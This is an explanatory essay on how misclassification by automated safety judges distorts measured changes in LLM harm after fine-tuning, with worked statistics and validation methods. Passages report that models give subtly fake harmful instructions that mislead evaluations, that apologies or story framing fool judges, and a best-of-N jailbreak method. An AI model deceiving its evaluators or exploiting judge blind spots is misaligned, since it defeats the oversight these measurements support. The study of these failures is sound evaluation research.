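Equal errors can distort a ratio much more than a difference. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalyzes a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which a questionnaire classified 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo as having normal function. The questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88. Correcting for its errors raised the ratio of the two rates from 3.5 to 18.8, but the difference only from 34 to about 40 percentage points.

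*Maternal major depression disorder misclassification errors* (Owora, 2022) describes a hypothetical survey in which a questionnaire with a specificity of 0.93 flags 60 of 460 pregnant women and 40 of 540 other women as depressed. The observed ratio of the two rates is 1.8. But about 38 false alarms would be expected among the 540 women even if none were depressed, so only two or three of the 40 flags are real. The corrected ratio is 14.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 45.4. Because a ratio this large depends on very few real cases in the comparison group, an analyst who knows that the observed ratio is too low may still have little idea what the true one is.

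### A judge that never raises a false alarm

If specificity is perfect, the false-positive term disappears and the flagged rate is simply p = Se·θ. With the same sensitivity for both models,

flagged RR = (Se·θ₁)/(Se·θ₀) = θ₁/θ₀ = RR

flagged difference = Se·θ₁ − Se·θ₀ = Se·(θ₁ − θ₀)

The ratio stays correct no matter how many harmful responses the judge misses, as long as it catches some. A judge that missed half of them would flag, on average, 2 of the starting model's responses and 8 of the fine-tuned model's. The ratio would still be 4, but the difference would fall from 3 points to 1.5.

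The judge with the highest J may be the best for measuring a difference but a poor one for measuring a ratio. Collot and colleagues also compare two judges of response format. The first has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the second has a sensitivity of 0.20 and made no false alarms. The first has the higher J, at 0.225 against 0.20. But if harm rose from 1% to 4%, a judge with the first pair of error rates would report a ratio of 1.25, while one with the second pair would report the true ratio of 4. Their two safety judges show the same conflict to a lesser degree, since A has the higher J but would report a ratio of 1.12, against 1.17 for B.

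The second format judge made no false alarms on 800 negative examples, but its false-positive rate could still be nearly 0.4%. At that rate, its flagged ratio would be about 2 instead of 4. This judge catches so few real cases that even a few false alarms affect the ratio.

When specificity is perfect and both groups have the same imperfect sensitivity, the odds ratio, unlike the risk ratio, stays nearly unchanged only if the outcome is rare. Cappelleri and Chambers use an example in which 80% of one group and 40% of the other respond to treatment, giving a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 6. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, the measured rates would be 40% and 20%. The risk ratio would still be 2, but the odds ratio would drop to 2.7.

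Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on this protection in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They had language models judge whether answers about politically sensitive images promoted the Chinese government's narrative. On 200 answers that human experts also labelled, their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly flagged three but missed 56% of those that most of the experts labelled as promoting the narrative. Yang and colleagues argue that their rates are therefore lower bounds, but that their odds ratios are approximately right.

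The first half of the argument holds as long as false alarms are rare compared with misses, but the second half depends on the outcome being rare, which is doubtful here. The judge flagged 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, an odds ratio of 3.1. If it caught only 44% of cases in both languages and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be about 36% and 13%, and the odds ratio about 3.7. The risk ratio would be 2.7 either way, so it would have been the safer choice. Both the odds ratio and the risk ratio also require equal sensitivity, and Yang and colleagues found signs that sensitivity differed between Chinese models and others.

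Specificity has to be very close to perfect for equal judge errors to leave a ratio nearly unchanged. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (2023) simulated tests that missed infections equally often among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. With a specificity of 1.00, the estimated odds ratio was typically only 1% to 3% too high. With a specificity of 0.99, it was already noticeably biased towards no effect.

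When a judge gives a score, researchers can increase specificity by raising the cut-off. CTSpedia recommends the most specific cut-off for estimating a ratio. On a five-point harmfulness scale, that would mean flagging only scores of 5. The judge would then miss more of the milder harms, but this would not distort the ratio if it missed the same share of harmful responses for both models. That condition is hard to meet because fine-tuning may make harmful responses more blatant as well as more frequent.

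### The rule that equal errors bias towards no effect

Epidemiologists often say that nondifferential misclassification biases a result "towards the null", meaning towards no effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024) repeats the rule for errors in measuring exposure, "with some exceptions". For a judge of harm with equal errors, the rule follows from the equations above. The difference is multiplied by J, and the ratio's distance from 1 is multiplied by J·θ₀/p₀. If J is above zero, both multipliers are in the range from 0 to 1, because p₀ is J·θ₀ plus the false-positive rate. The flagged result therefore lies between no effect and the true effect, whether fine-tuning made the model more harmful or less. If the harm rates are the same, the flagged rates are also the same, on average.

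When J is zero, a real change in harm does not affect the measured rate. When J is negative, the judge flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones, so a rise in harm looks like a fall. When Fiedler had Mistral Large mark one model's answers to biology questions, the judge's estimated J was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so its true J could have been zero or negative.

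The outcome must also have only two values, and the judge's error rates must be equal for that two-valued outcome. A judge that applies a five-point scale the same way to every response can still break this condition once researchers split its scores into "harmful" and "harmless". If it recognises blatant harm more reliably than mild harm, and fine-tuning changes the mix of the two, its overall sensitivity changes too. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, describe the same problem for exposures that researchers collapse into fewer categories, and add that even small departures from equal error rates can produce a substantial bias away from no effect.

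Finally, the judge's errors must be independent of other errors in the study. In medicine, a confused patient may misreport both the drug and the illness, which can create a false link between them. A fine-tuning study mostly avoids this problem because the researchers know which model wrote each response. It can still occur if the same judge also sorts responses by topic and the study reports the change for each topic. A single misreading could then make both the topic and the harm label wrong.

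Even when all these conditions hold, the rule describes an average over many repetitions of a study and doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is too low. Jurek and colleagues trace the mistake of applying it to a single result back to at least 1958, in a paper on circumcision and cervical cancer. They simulated studies of 10,000 people with equal errors in the record of who was exposed. In one set, the true risk ratio was 1.5, the starting risk was 1%, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. The average estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19% of the simulated studies gave a ratio above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1.

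In the running example, chance is much more likely to push the flagged rise above the true rise than to push the flagged ratio above the true ratio. If the developer repeated the test many times with 400 fresh responses from each model, the flagged rise would average 2.43 points. It would exceed the true 3 points in about a third of the tests, and in about 6% the fine-tuned model would get fewer flags than the starting model. The flagged ratio would exceed the true value of 4 in well under 1% of tests, because false positives lower it so much. A developer who finds a ratio of 1.5 with this judge can therefore be fairly sure that the true ratio is higher if it is anywhere near 4, but can't be nearly as sure after finding a rise of 2.4 points that the true rise is larger.

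A developer who finds no change cannot claim that harm increased and judge errors masked the increase if the only evidence is that the measurement is imperfect. Goldstein and colleagues rule out that inference.

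## When fine-tuning changes the judge's error rates

If a judge has the same error rates for both models, its errors shrink the measured effect on average. This rule fails if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the models. That risk is often modest in a drug study, because taking a new pill seldom changes how a hospital codes a heart attack. Fine-tuning, however, changes the text the judge reads. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on five datasets with average answer lengths ranging from one token (a word or part of a word) to 676. A model trained on one-token answers may reply with a single letter to everything, even a harmful request. Fine-tuning can also change a model's formatting, remove its apologies or make it incoherent, and several of these changes affect judges' verdicts.

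The error rates can shift even though the judge is the same program with the same instructions. Its false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of harmless response that a model gives:

false-positive rate = sum over kinds of harmless response of (share of that kind × false-positive rate for that kind)

Suppose the starting model's harmless responses are all fluent refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 4% of them. After fine-tuning, 13% of the harmless responses are meaningless fragments, and the judge flags half of those. The false-positive rate becomes 0.87 × 0.04 + 0.13 × 0.50, or 10%, so specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.90.

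### The algebra of unequal errors

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, and mark the starting model's quantities with 0 and the fine-tuned model's with 1. Each flagged rate follows the same equation as before, but with its own error rates:

p₀ = Se₀·θ₀ + f₀·(1 − θ₀)

p₁ = Se₁·θ₁ + f₁·(1 − θ₁)

Subtracting the first from the second and regrouping gives

p₁ − p₀ = J₁·(θ₁ − θ₀) + (1 − θ₀)·(f₁ − f₀) + θ₀·(Se₁ − Se₀)

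The first term is the real change in harm, shrunk by the judge's J on the fine-tuned model. The other two terms can be large even if harm did not change, and their weights depend on the starting harm rate. When harm is rare, a small drift in specificity distorts the reported change far more than a large drift in sensitivity. If the starting rate is 1%, for example, each extra point of false-positive rate adds 0.99 points to the reported change, while each extra point of sensitivity adds only 0.01.

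Now suppose that fine-tuning leaves the harm rate at 1% but lowers the judge's specificity from 0.96 to 0.90. The starting model's flagged rate is still 4.8%, but the fine-tuned model's is now

0.85 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 10.8%

Out of 400 responses from each model, the judge flags about 19 before fine-tuning and 43 after. An average of 3.4 flags are correct both times, so all the additional flags are false alarms. The developer would report that harmful responses had more than doubled.

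A significance test would not catch this error. If the two flagged rates were really equal, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time, so the developer would correctly conclude that the flagged rates differ. But the test doesn't show whether the harm rates differ, and more prompts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. This is a systematic error, which EFSA describes as one that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

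The bias can also go the other way. In every row below, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96 on the starting model's responses and flags 4.8% of them. Only the stated error rate changes after fine-tuning.

| True harm rate | Judge's error rates after fine-tuning | Flagged rate after | Reported change | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 1% | Specificity 0.90 | 10.8% | +5.9 points | 2.2 |
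| 1% → 4% | Unchanged | 7.2% | +2.4 points | 1.5 |
| 1% → 4% | Specificity 0.90 | 13.0% | +8.2 points | 2.7 |
| 1% → 4% | Specificity 0.985 | 4.8% | 0.0 points | 1.0 |
| 1% → 4% | Specificity 0.995 | 3.9% | −0.9 points | 0.8 |
| 1% → 4% | Sensitivity 0.24 | 4.8% | 0.0 points | 1.0 |

A 2.5-point rise in specificity is enough to hide a fourfold increase in harm, and a 3.5-point rise makes the increase look like an improvement. Specificity could rise this way if the starting model gave long safety lectures that mentioned dangerous details and the fine-tuned model refused in one curt sentence. Sensitivity would have to fall from 0.85 to 0.24 to hide the same increase. In the third row, the reported difference is nearly three times too large but the reported ratio is too small, so the two measures can err in opposite directions.

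Perfect specificity protects the ratio only if sensitivity is equal. Without false alarms, the flagged ratio is

flagged RR = RR × Se₁/Se₀

so a judge whose sensitivity halves after fine-tuning would turn a true ratio of 4 into 2. In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a gap of five points was enough to matter. When the test caught 97.5% of infections among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high. With the two sensitivities swapped, it was 4% too low.

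### How far error rates can differ

Fiedler measured the same judges on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second, and the judge Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. On maths questions, the gaps between models were 0.12 and 0.03, small enough to be chance. So a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which model's answers it marks, at least for some subjects, and a correction that assumes equal accuracy can get the direction of a change wrong. These judges were marking answers right or wrong, and the two models came from different companies, so the gap may be smaller between a model and its fine-tuned version.

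A judge can also score well overall but make errors much more often on some kinds of prompt than on others. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using six kinds of prompt, and had an automatic scorer flag answers that made unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, where F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1. But the scorer wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable answers under one kind of prompt, and 1 of 38 under another.

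With counts that small, the spread in false-positive rates could still be due to chance, so Crayton also tested a comparison directly. By the scorer's labels, a follow-up expressing the user's confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up. When a second language model labelled the same 300 pairs of answers, the rise was 2.3 points, and its confidence interval included zero. By that measure, the scorer overstated the rise by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. No human labelled these answers, so the second model's labels could also be wrong. Still, the experiment shows why a single accuracy figure for the judge, pooled over both models, can't establish that the measured difference between them is accurate.

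### Single letters flagged as harmful

The clearest case from fine-tuning itself comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues. They fine-tuned each of four small chat models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on each of five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions from the 2023 experiment. The other four had answers that a program could check: school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each pairing of model and dataset, they used four settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. After each of five passes through the data, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

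Every checkpoint then answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from four public sets, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was harmful. On the Alpaca checkpoints, a second evaluator, from SORRY-Bench and trained on human labels, judged whether the model had complied. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard flagged, before fine-tuning and for the checkpoint that did best on its task.

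| Model | Before | After multiple-choice questions (ARC) | After true-or-false questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The large changes in Qwen-3-4B's harm rate in the third row, a sharp rise after fine-tuning on science questions and a fall to nearly zero after reading questions, seem to reflect the format of its responses more than their safety. The correct answers in ARC, the science dataset, are single letters, and the model had learned to give similar answers to everything. At a randomly chosen ARC checkpoint, most responses to the safety prompts were incoherent single characters, and Llama Guard labeled many of them unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think this is because such exchanges look nothing like the text on which Meta trained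 the judge. The judge may also rely on the prompt, which is always alarming, when it has no real response to assess.

Responses that get the same label from the judge can differ greatly. In one example, a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked for help destroying the evidence. Llama Guard flagged Llama-3.1-8B's response both before and after the model was trained on BoolQ. The original model refused in its first sentence but then gave tips on cleaning bloodstained clothes without raising suspicion, while the fine-tuned model answered only "FALSE".

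We don't know how much of the rise to 48.7% was false, because the inspected checkpoint may not be the one in the table. The fall to 5.2% after BoolQ deserves as much suspicion, because a model that replies "False" to a request for poison does no harm but hasn't become better at recognising dangerous requests. A few one-word answers are harmful, such as "True" in reply to a bigoted question, so a rule that marked every one-word answer as harmless would also produce errors.

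To detect incoherence, Vishnubhotla and colleagues calculated each response's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model, in this case the older GPT-2:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. Fluent English scores low and gibberish scores high. Among the Qwen-3-4B checkpoints, those with higher perplexity also tended to have higher flagged rates. The judge was partly mistaking lost ability for lost safety.

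The same problem can make a safety method look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA adjusts the fine-tuned parameters to keep them close to the changes that originally made the model safe. With SafeLoRA, Qwen-3-4B's flagged rate after fine-tuning on ARC was 5.8% instead of 48.7%, and its accuracy was about one point lower. But SafeLoRA also reduced incoherence on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, so some of the drop in the flagged rate may have occurred because the judge could assess the answers properly.

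Even with fluent responses, the direction of the change could depend on the evaluator or the benchmark. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and last passes while the compliance rate rose overall. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, the final harmfulness rate was well below the starting rate on the SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on a set of prompts from BeaverTails, another safety benchmark. These reversals can occur without any judge errors, because a model can comply more often while giving less dangerous answers, or get safer on one set of requests and less safe on another. A study with one evaluator and one benchmark would have reported only one of these directions.

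Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety results. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, for example as multiple-choice questions for a model that will only answer those. The rewritten prompts are closer to how people would use the model, but they change what the study measures, because forcing a model to choose an answer can get around its refusals.

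### Style alone can change the verdict

Incoherence is an extreme case, and a fine-tuned model that writes perfectly good prose can also change a judge's error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, started with 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story, keeping the meaning. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels gave the same label to at least 99% of the rewritten responses in each style. Four automatic judges were less steady, especially with stories:

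| Judge | Missed harmful responses, original → story | Flagged harmless responses, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Three judges became more lenient and one became stricter. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four. The test used only 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, so Llama Guard's three extra false alarms could easily be chance. But the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses, which raised its false-negative rate by 0.24.

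If those rates held more widely, they could reverse a result. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on fiction, and it begins to answer everything as a story while its harm rate rises from 1% to 4%. The HarmBench classifier would flag 22.7% of responses before fine-tuning (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.22 × 0.99) and 16.0% after (0.64 × 0.04 + 0.14 × 0.96), so the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

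Apologies can also mislead a judge. Safe models often refuse with "I'm sorry", so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 language models pairs of responses and asked which was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one opened with an apology and a refusal. The right answer was a tie, but most judges favoured the apologetic version, in the worst case by a net 98%.

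A second test, closer to an ordinary evaluation, compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with the five most sensitive judges but lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Making responses wordier without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points, so length itself seems to matter less than people tend to assume.

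These are preferences between two responses and can't be converted into sensitivity or specificity, but they suggest how fine-tuning could mislead a judge. If the starting model apologises before giving partial help and the fine-tuned model gives the same help without the apology, many judges would probably flag the fine-tuned model more often. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily more resistant to such cues, so high agreement doesn't rule out the problem.

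More recent judges generally do better. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added fixed sentences to responses and left the rest unchanged. Changes of tone alone rarely changed most judges' verdicts, but two judges were clearly vulnerable, and an empty refusal placed before harmful text often fooled one of them. How often depended strongly on which model had written the text, and this unevenness makes comparisons of harm rates unreliable.

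### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

A response can also look dangerous but contain nothing that would help anyone do harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a harmful response as one that is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. It tested judges on responses that lacked one of these properties. GPT-4o, using the five-point scoring guide from the 2023 fine-tuning experiment, gave an average of 4.66 to responses that merely repeated the request. It gave the maximum of 5 to empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide. Harmful responses that refused at first and then complied averaged lower, at 4.01.

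A more explicit guide fixed part of this problem. Under StrongREJECT, which counts unspecific answers as refusals, repeated requests scored an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Empty promises were harder to fix. GPT-4o gave them 0.96 out of 1 even with the JailbreakBench guide, which explicitly classifies them as safe. This matters for fine-tuning because instruction datasets teach models to start helpfully. A small model might learn the cheerful opening without having the dangerous knowledge to follow it, and a cut-off of 5 would count all of those responses as harmful.

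*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with instructions that sound right but are subtly wrong or harmless in practice. This tendency varies unpredictably, even within a family of models, and more capable models are better at making the false instructions convincing. Fine-tuning might increase or reduce the tendency.

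If fine-tuning reduced the judge's false-positive rate, real harm could rise without any change in the flagged rate. Suppose the starting model gives real help on 1% of the prompts and fake help on another 3%, and the fine-tuned model gives real help on all 4%. A judge that can't tell fake help from real help flags 85% of both, plus 4% of the remaining responses. It therefore flags 7.2% of each model's responses. The flagged rate doesn't show the fourfold rise in harm because fake help raised the judge's false-positive rate only for the starting model.

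Whether fake help is a false positive depends on the definition of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail. That definition is reasonable for studying whether a model is willing to help, but misleading for studying the damage it could do. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) handles this by having GPT-4o rate how specific and actionable the harmful content is, separately from whether the model refused. A response counts as actionable only if it isn't a refusal and its rating reaches a chosen threshold. GPT-4o's ratings may be wrong about what would work, and checking them properly requires an expert.

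### Signs that the errors have changed

The most informative check is to read the flagged responses from both models, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one. In the running example, if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, about 3 of the starting model's 19 flagged responses are truly harmful, compared with about 14 of the fine-tuned model's 29. If only the judge's specificity changed, the reader would find about 3 harmful responses among the starting model's 19 and about 3 among the fine-tuned model's 43. When the number of flags rises but the number of truly harmful responses among them does not, false alarms caused the rise. The reader should also check a sample of the responses that the judge passed, in case it now misses more harm.

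Reading also shows what kind of mistake the judge is making. Forty flagged single letters are hard to overlook once somebody opens the file.

A second judge can also help reveal whether error rates differ between the two models. A judge with the same error rates on both models and a J above zero gets the direction of a change right on average. So if two judges define harm the same way, but one finds a clear rise and the other a clear fall, at least one of them has different error rates for the two models. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that their error rates are the same for both models, because apologies or empty promises can mislead both judges.

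The second judge can be the same model with reworded instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of responses from six models, using twelve versions of a judging prompt that all had the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's flagged rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The gap between these two models was about 10 points with one wording and 32 with another. Prompts that asked for one overall verdict, instead of a claim-by-claim check, raised the average rate for five of the models and lowered it for the sixth, MiniMax M2. Zhang had no human labels, so couldn't determine which wording was best. Most of the instability came from requests involving copyright, where the flagged rate moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in every other category.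 Breaking a reported change down by topic can show where the judge's standards are least settled.

Coherence is the easiest thing to check. Perplexity helps, but it can be low for a fluent answer to the wrong question, and for a one-letter response it depends on a single token. Comparing the two models' typical response lengths also helps, as does counting responses that are only a few characters long or that repeat the prompt.

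If the fine-tuned model has picked up an odd habit, the developer can test the judge on that habit. For a model that answers with single letters, the developer can pair each of the 400 prompts with the response "B" and run the judge on every pair. Almost none of those responses can be harmful, so the share that the judge flags is close to its false-positive rate for such answers.

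## Checking the judge against human labels

Pairing every prompt with the response "B" measures the judge's false-positive rate on that response only. People have to label a sample of real responses from both models to measure the judge's error rates on everything the models write. Goldstein and colleagues call this internal validation when the sample comes from the study's own data. External validation takes error rates from other data and works only if those data are interchangeable with the study's own. A judge's published error rates are always external, since they come from other models and usually from other prompts. Goldstein and colleagues also consider it safer to assume by default that error rates differ between the groups compared, because most validation studies are too small to show that they are equal.

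### Running a validation study

Checking a judge starts with a written labelling rule. The human raters and the judge have to answer the same question, or differences in definition will look like judge errors. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), both answered whether the response gave meaningful help with the harmful request. The raters separately marked whether it refused and whether it was coherent, which keeps gibberish out of the harm label. The rule should include examples of hard cases, such as partial help, instructions that wouldn't work and one-word answers. Researchers should write it before choosing a judge, because *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that judges adapt poorly to definitions of safety other than their usual one.

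Next, the researchers draw responses at random from each model and shuffle them together. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote a response or what the judge decided. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* kept the judge's verdicts in a separate file. A response of "B" will inevitably show that the fine-tuned model wrote it, but the verdict can still be hidden.

Two people then label every response independently, and the study reports how often they agreed. They settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third reader, still without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code that relies on invented software packages, had researchers label 138 responses blind, but they then rechecked every response on which they and the judge disagreed. The final agreement was 94%. This kind of recheck can raise agreement with the judge but never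 lower it, because nobody rechecks the responses on which the person and the judge made the same mistake. Rechecking the responses on which the two people disagreed is fairer.

The study should report all four counts for each model: harmful and flagged, harmful and passed, harmless and flagged, and harmless and passed. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% from 270 labelled responses. But these rates divide the 10 false positives and 26 false negatives by all 270 responses, rather than by the number of harmless and harmful responses respectively. The published precision of 94.4% implies that about 75 responses were harmless and 195 harmful, so both error rates were about 13%. A reader who corrected the harm rate using a specificity of 0.96 instead of about 0.87 would get a badly wrong answer.

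### Finding harmful responses when there are few

The 400 responses in the running example are too few to validate the judge on the starting model, because only about four of them are harmful. Suppose the developer samples 25 responses to each prompt, or 10,000 in all. At a 1% harm rate, 100 are harmful. The judge flags 85 of these and 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a total of 481. The 9,519 responses it passed include the 15 harmful ones it missed.

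People can read all 481 flagged responses in a few days. The unflagged responses are harder to check, because a sample of 500 will contain only 0.8 harmful ones on average.

The usual compromise is to sample separately from the flagged and unflagged responses, and then to weight each group by its true size:

harm rate = share flagged × (harmful share of labelled flagged responses) + share unflagged × (harmful share of labelled unflagged responses)

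*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) calls this kind of estimate the stratified human mean. The judge influences only which responses people read, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. If people label 500 of the 9,519 unflagged responses, each labeled response represents about 19 unflagged ones. The table shows what the developer would conclude, depending on which responses happen to be sampled.

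| Harmful responses found among 500 unflagged | Chance of this | Estimated harm rate (true: 1%) | Estimated sensitivity (true: 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.85% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.04% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.23% | 0.69 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 1.42% or more | 0.60 or less |

The estimate of the harm rate is reasonably good, with a typical error of 0.16 percentage points. The error would have been 0.30 points if people had labelled the same number of responses (981) drawn at random from the whole 10,000. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity is close to a guess. For the fine-tuned model, the judge missed 60 harmful responses among 9,276, and a sample of 500 would include about three of them. The developer would therefore know the judge's sensitivity somewhat better after fine-tuning than before.

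Researchers sometimes forget to apply the weights. A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses has a different mix from the full set, so unweighted accuracy on the sample doesn't describe the full set. *MUSE* (2026) describes a safety evaluation that used such a sample. Weighting it to match the full set raised Cohen's kappa between the judge and humans from 0.61 to 0.67 for one of the evaluation's two definitions of success. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) leaves out accuracy for this reason and reports precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). Oversampling flagged responses doesn't distort precision, which is calculated only from those responses, but sensitivity must still be weighted.

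Researchers can find missed harm with fewer human labels by running a second judge on the responses that the first judge did not flag. Suppose the second judge flags 500 of the 9,519 unflagged responses, including 12 of the 15 harmful ones. Labelling those 500 would find all 12. The researchers must also label a sample of the remaining 9,019 to learn what both judges miss. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend human audits in which every response has a known, nonzero chance of selection, because the result's validity then depends on a procedure the evaluator controls.

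### What labels on flagged responses can show

Many studies check only the responses the judge flagged. Similarly, doctors often biopsy patients with an abnormal scan but send most of the others home. The resulting error is called *verification bias*. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that uses the weights described above.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. It is normal for 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. An analyst who uses only the biopsied patients gets a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that the unbiopsied patients in each group are like the biopsied ones:

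sensitivity = (100 × 50/75) / (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) = 57%

Specificity rises to 91%. The scan that looked sensitive but unspecific is the opposite.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the count of missed cases. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with two it would have been 77%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

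The correction also assumes that only the test result determined who had a biopsy. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues note that under this assumption predictive values are unbiased without correction, but sensitivity and specificity are not. If people choose flagged responses to label because they look interesting, even the positive predictive value will be wrong. Researchers also shouldn't have experts read the flagged responses and cheaper labellers read the rest. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures that planned X-rays for patients who tested positive and a telephone call for those who tested negative. Once they corrected for the difference, the test no longer met the chosen standard for ruling out a fracture.

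These mistakes are common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major journals had verification bias.

Labels on flagged responses still give the positive predictive value directly and, when harm is rare, a good estimate of the false-positive rate. In the 10,000 responses, the 396 false alarms are 4.0% of the harmless responses if the judge missed 15 harmful ones and 4.1% if it missed 200. Labeling every flagged response can also recover the risk ratio, because it removes the false alarms. This works only if the judge is equally sensitive for both models, which labels on flagged responses can't confirm.

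This approach fails if a judge flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's assistant for ordering food and drink. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read all of them confirmed 23 defects. The language model that scored the conversations had often noted such defects, but the gate did not use its scores. A validation study therefore has to test the exact output used to calculate the published rate.

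### The Coin Flip audit

The largest recent check of safety judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit that Schwinn and colleagues published in March 2026. They sent HarmBench requests to four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, some unaltered and the rest through four attack methods. One of these methods, "best-of-N", randomly changes the characters of a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful.

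Human labellers then scored 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and got the other 4,272 from a commercial service, whose workers first had to pass a quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of these assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

Four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) were compared with human labels on 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%, and many of the judges' scores were close to that. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless didn't help. JailJudge's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores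 a random harmful response above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on the Llama model.

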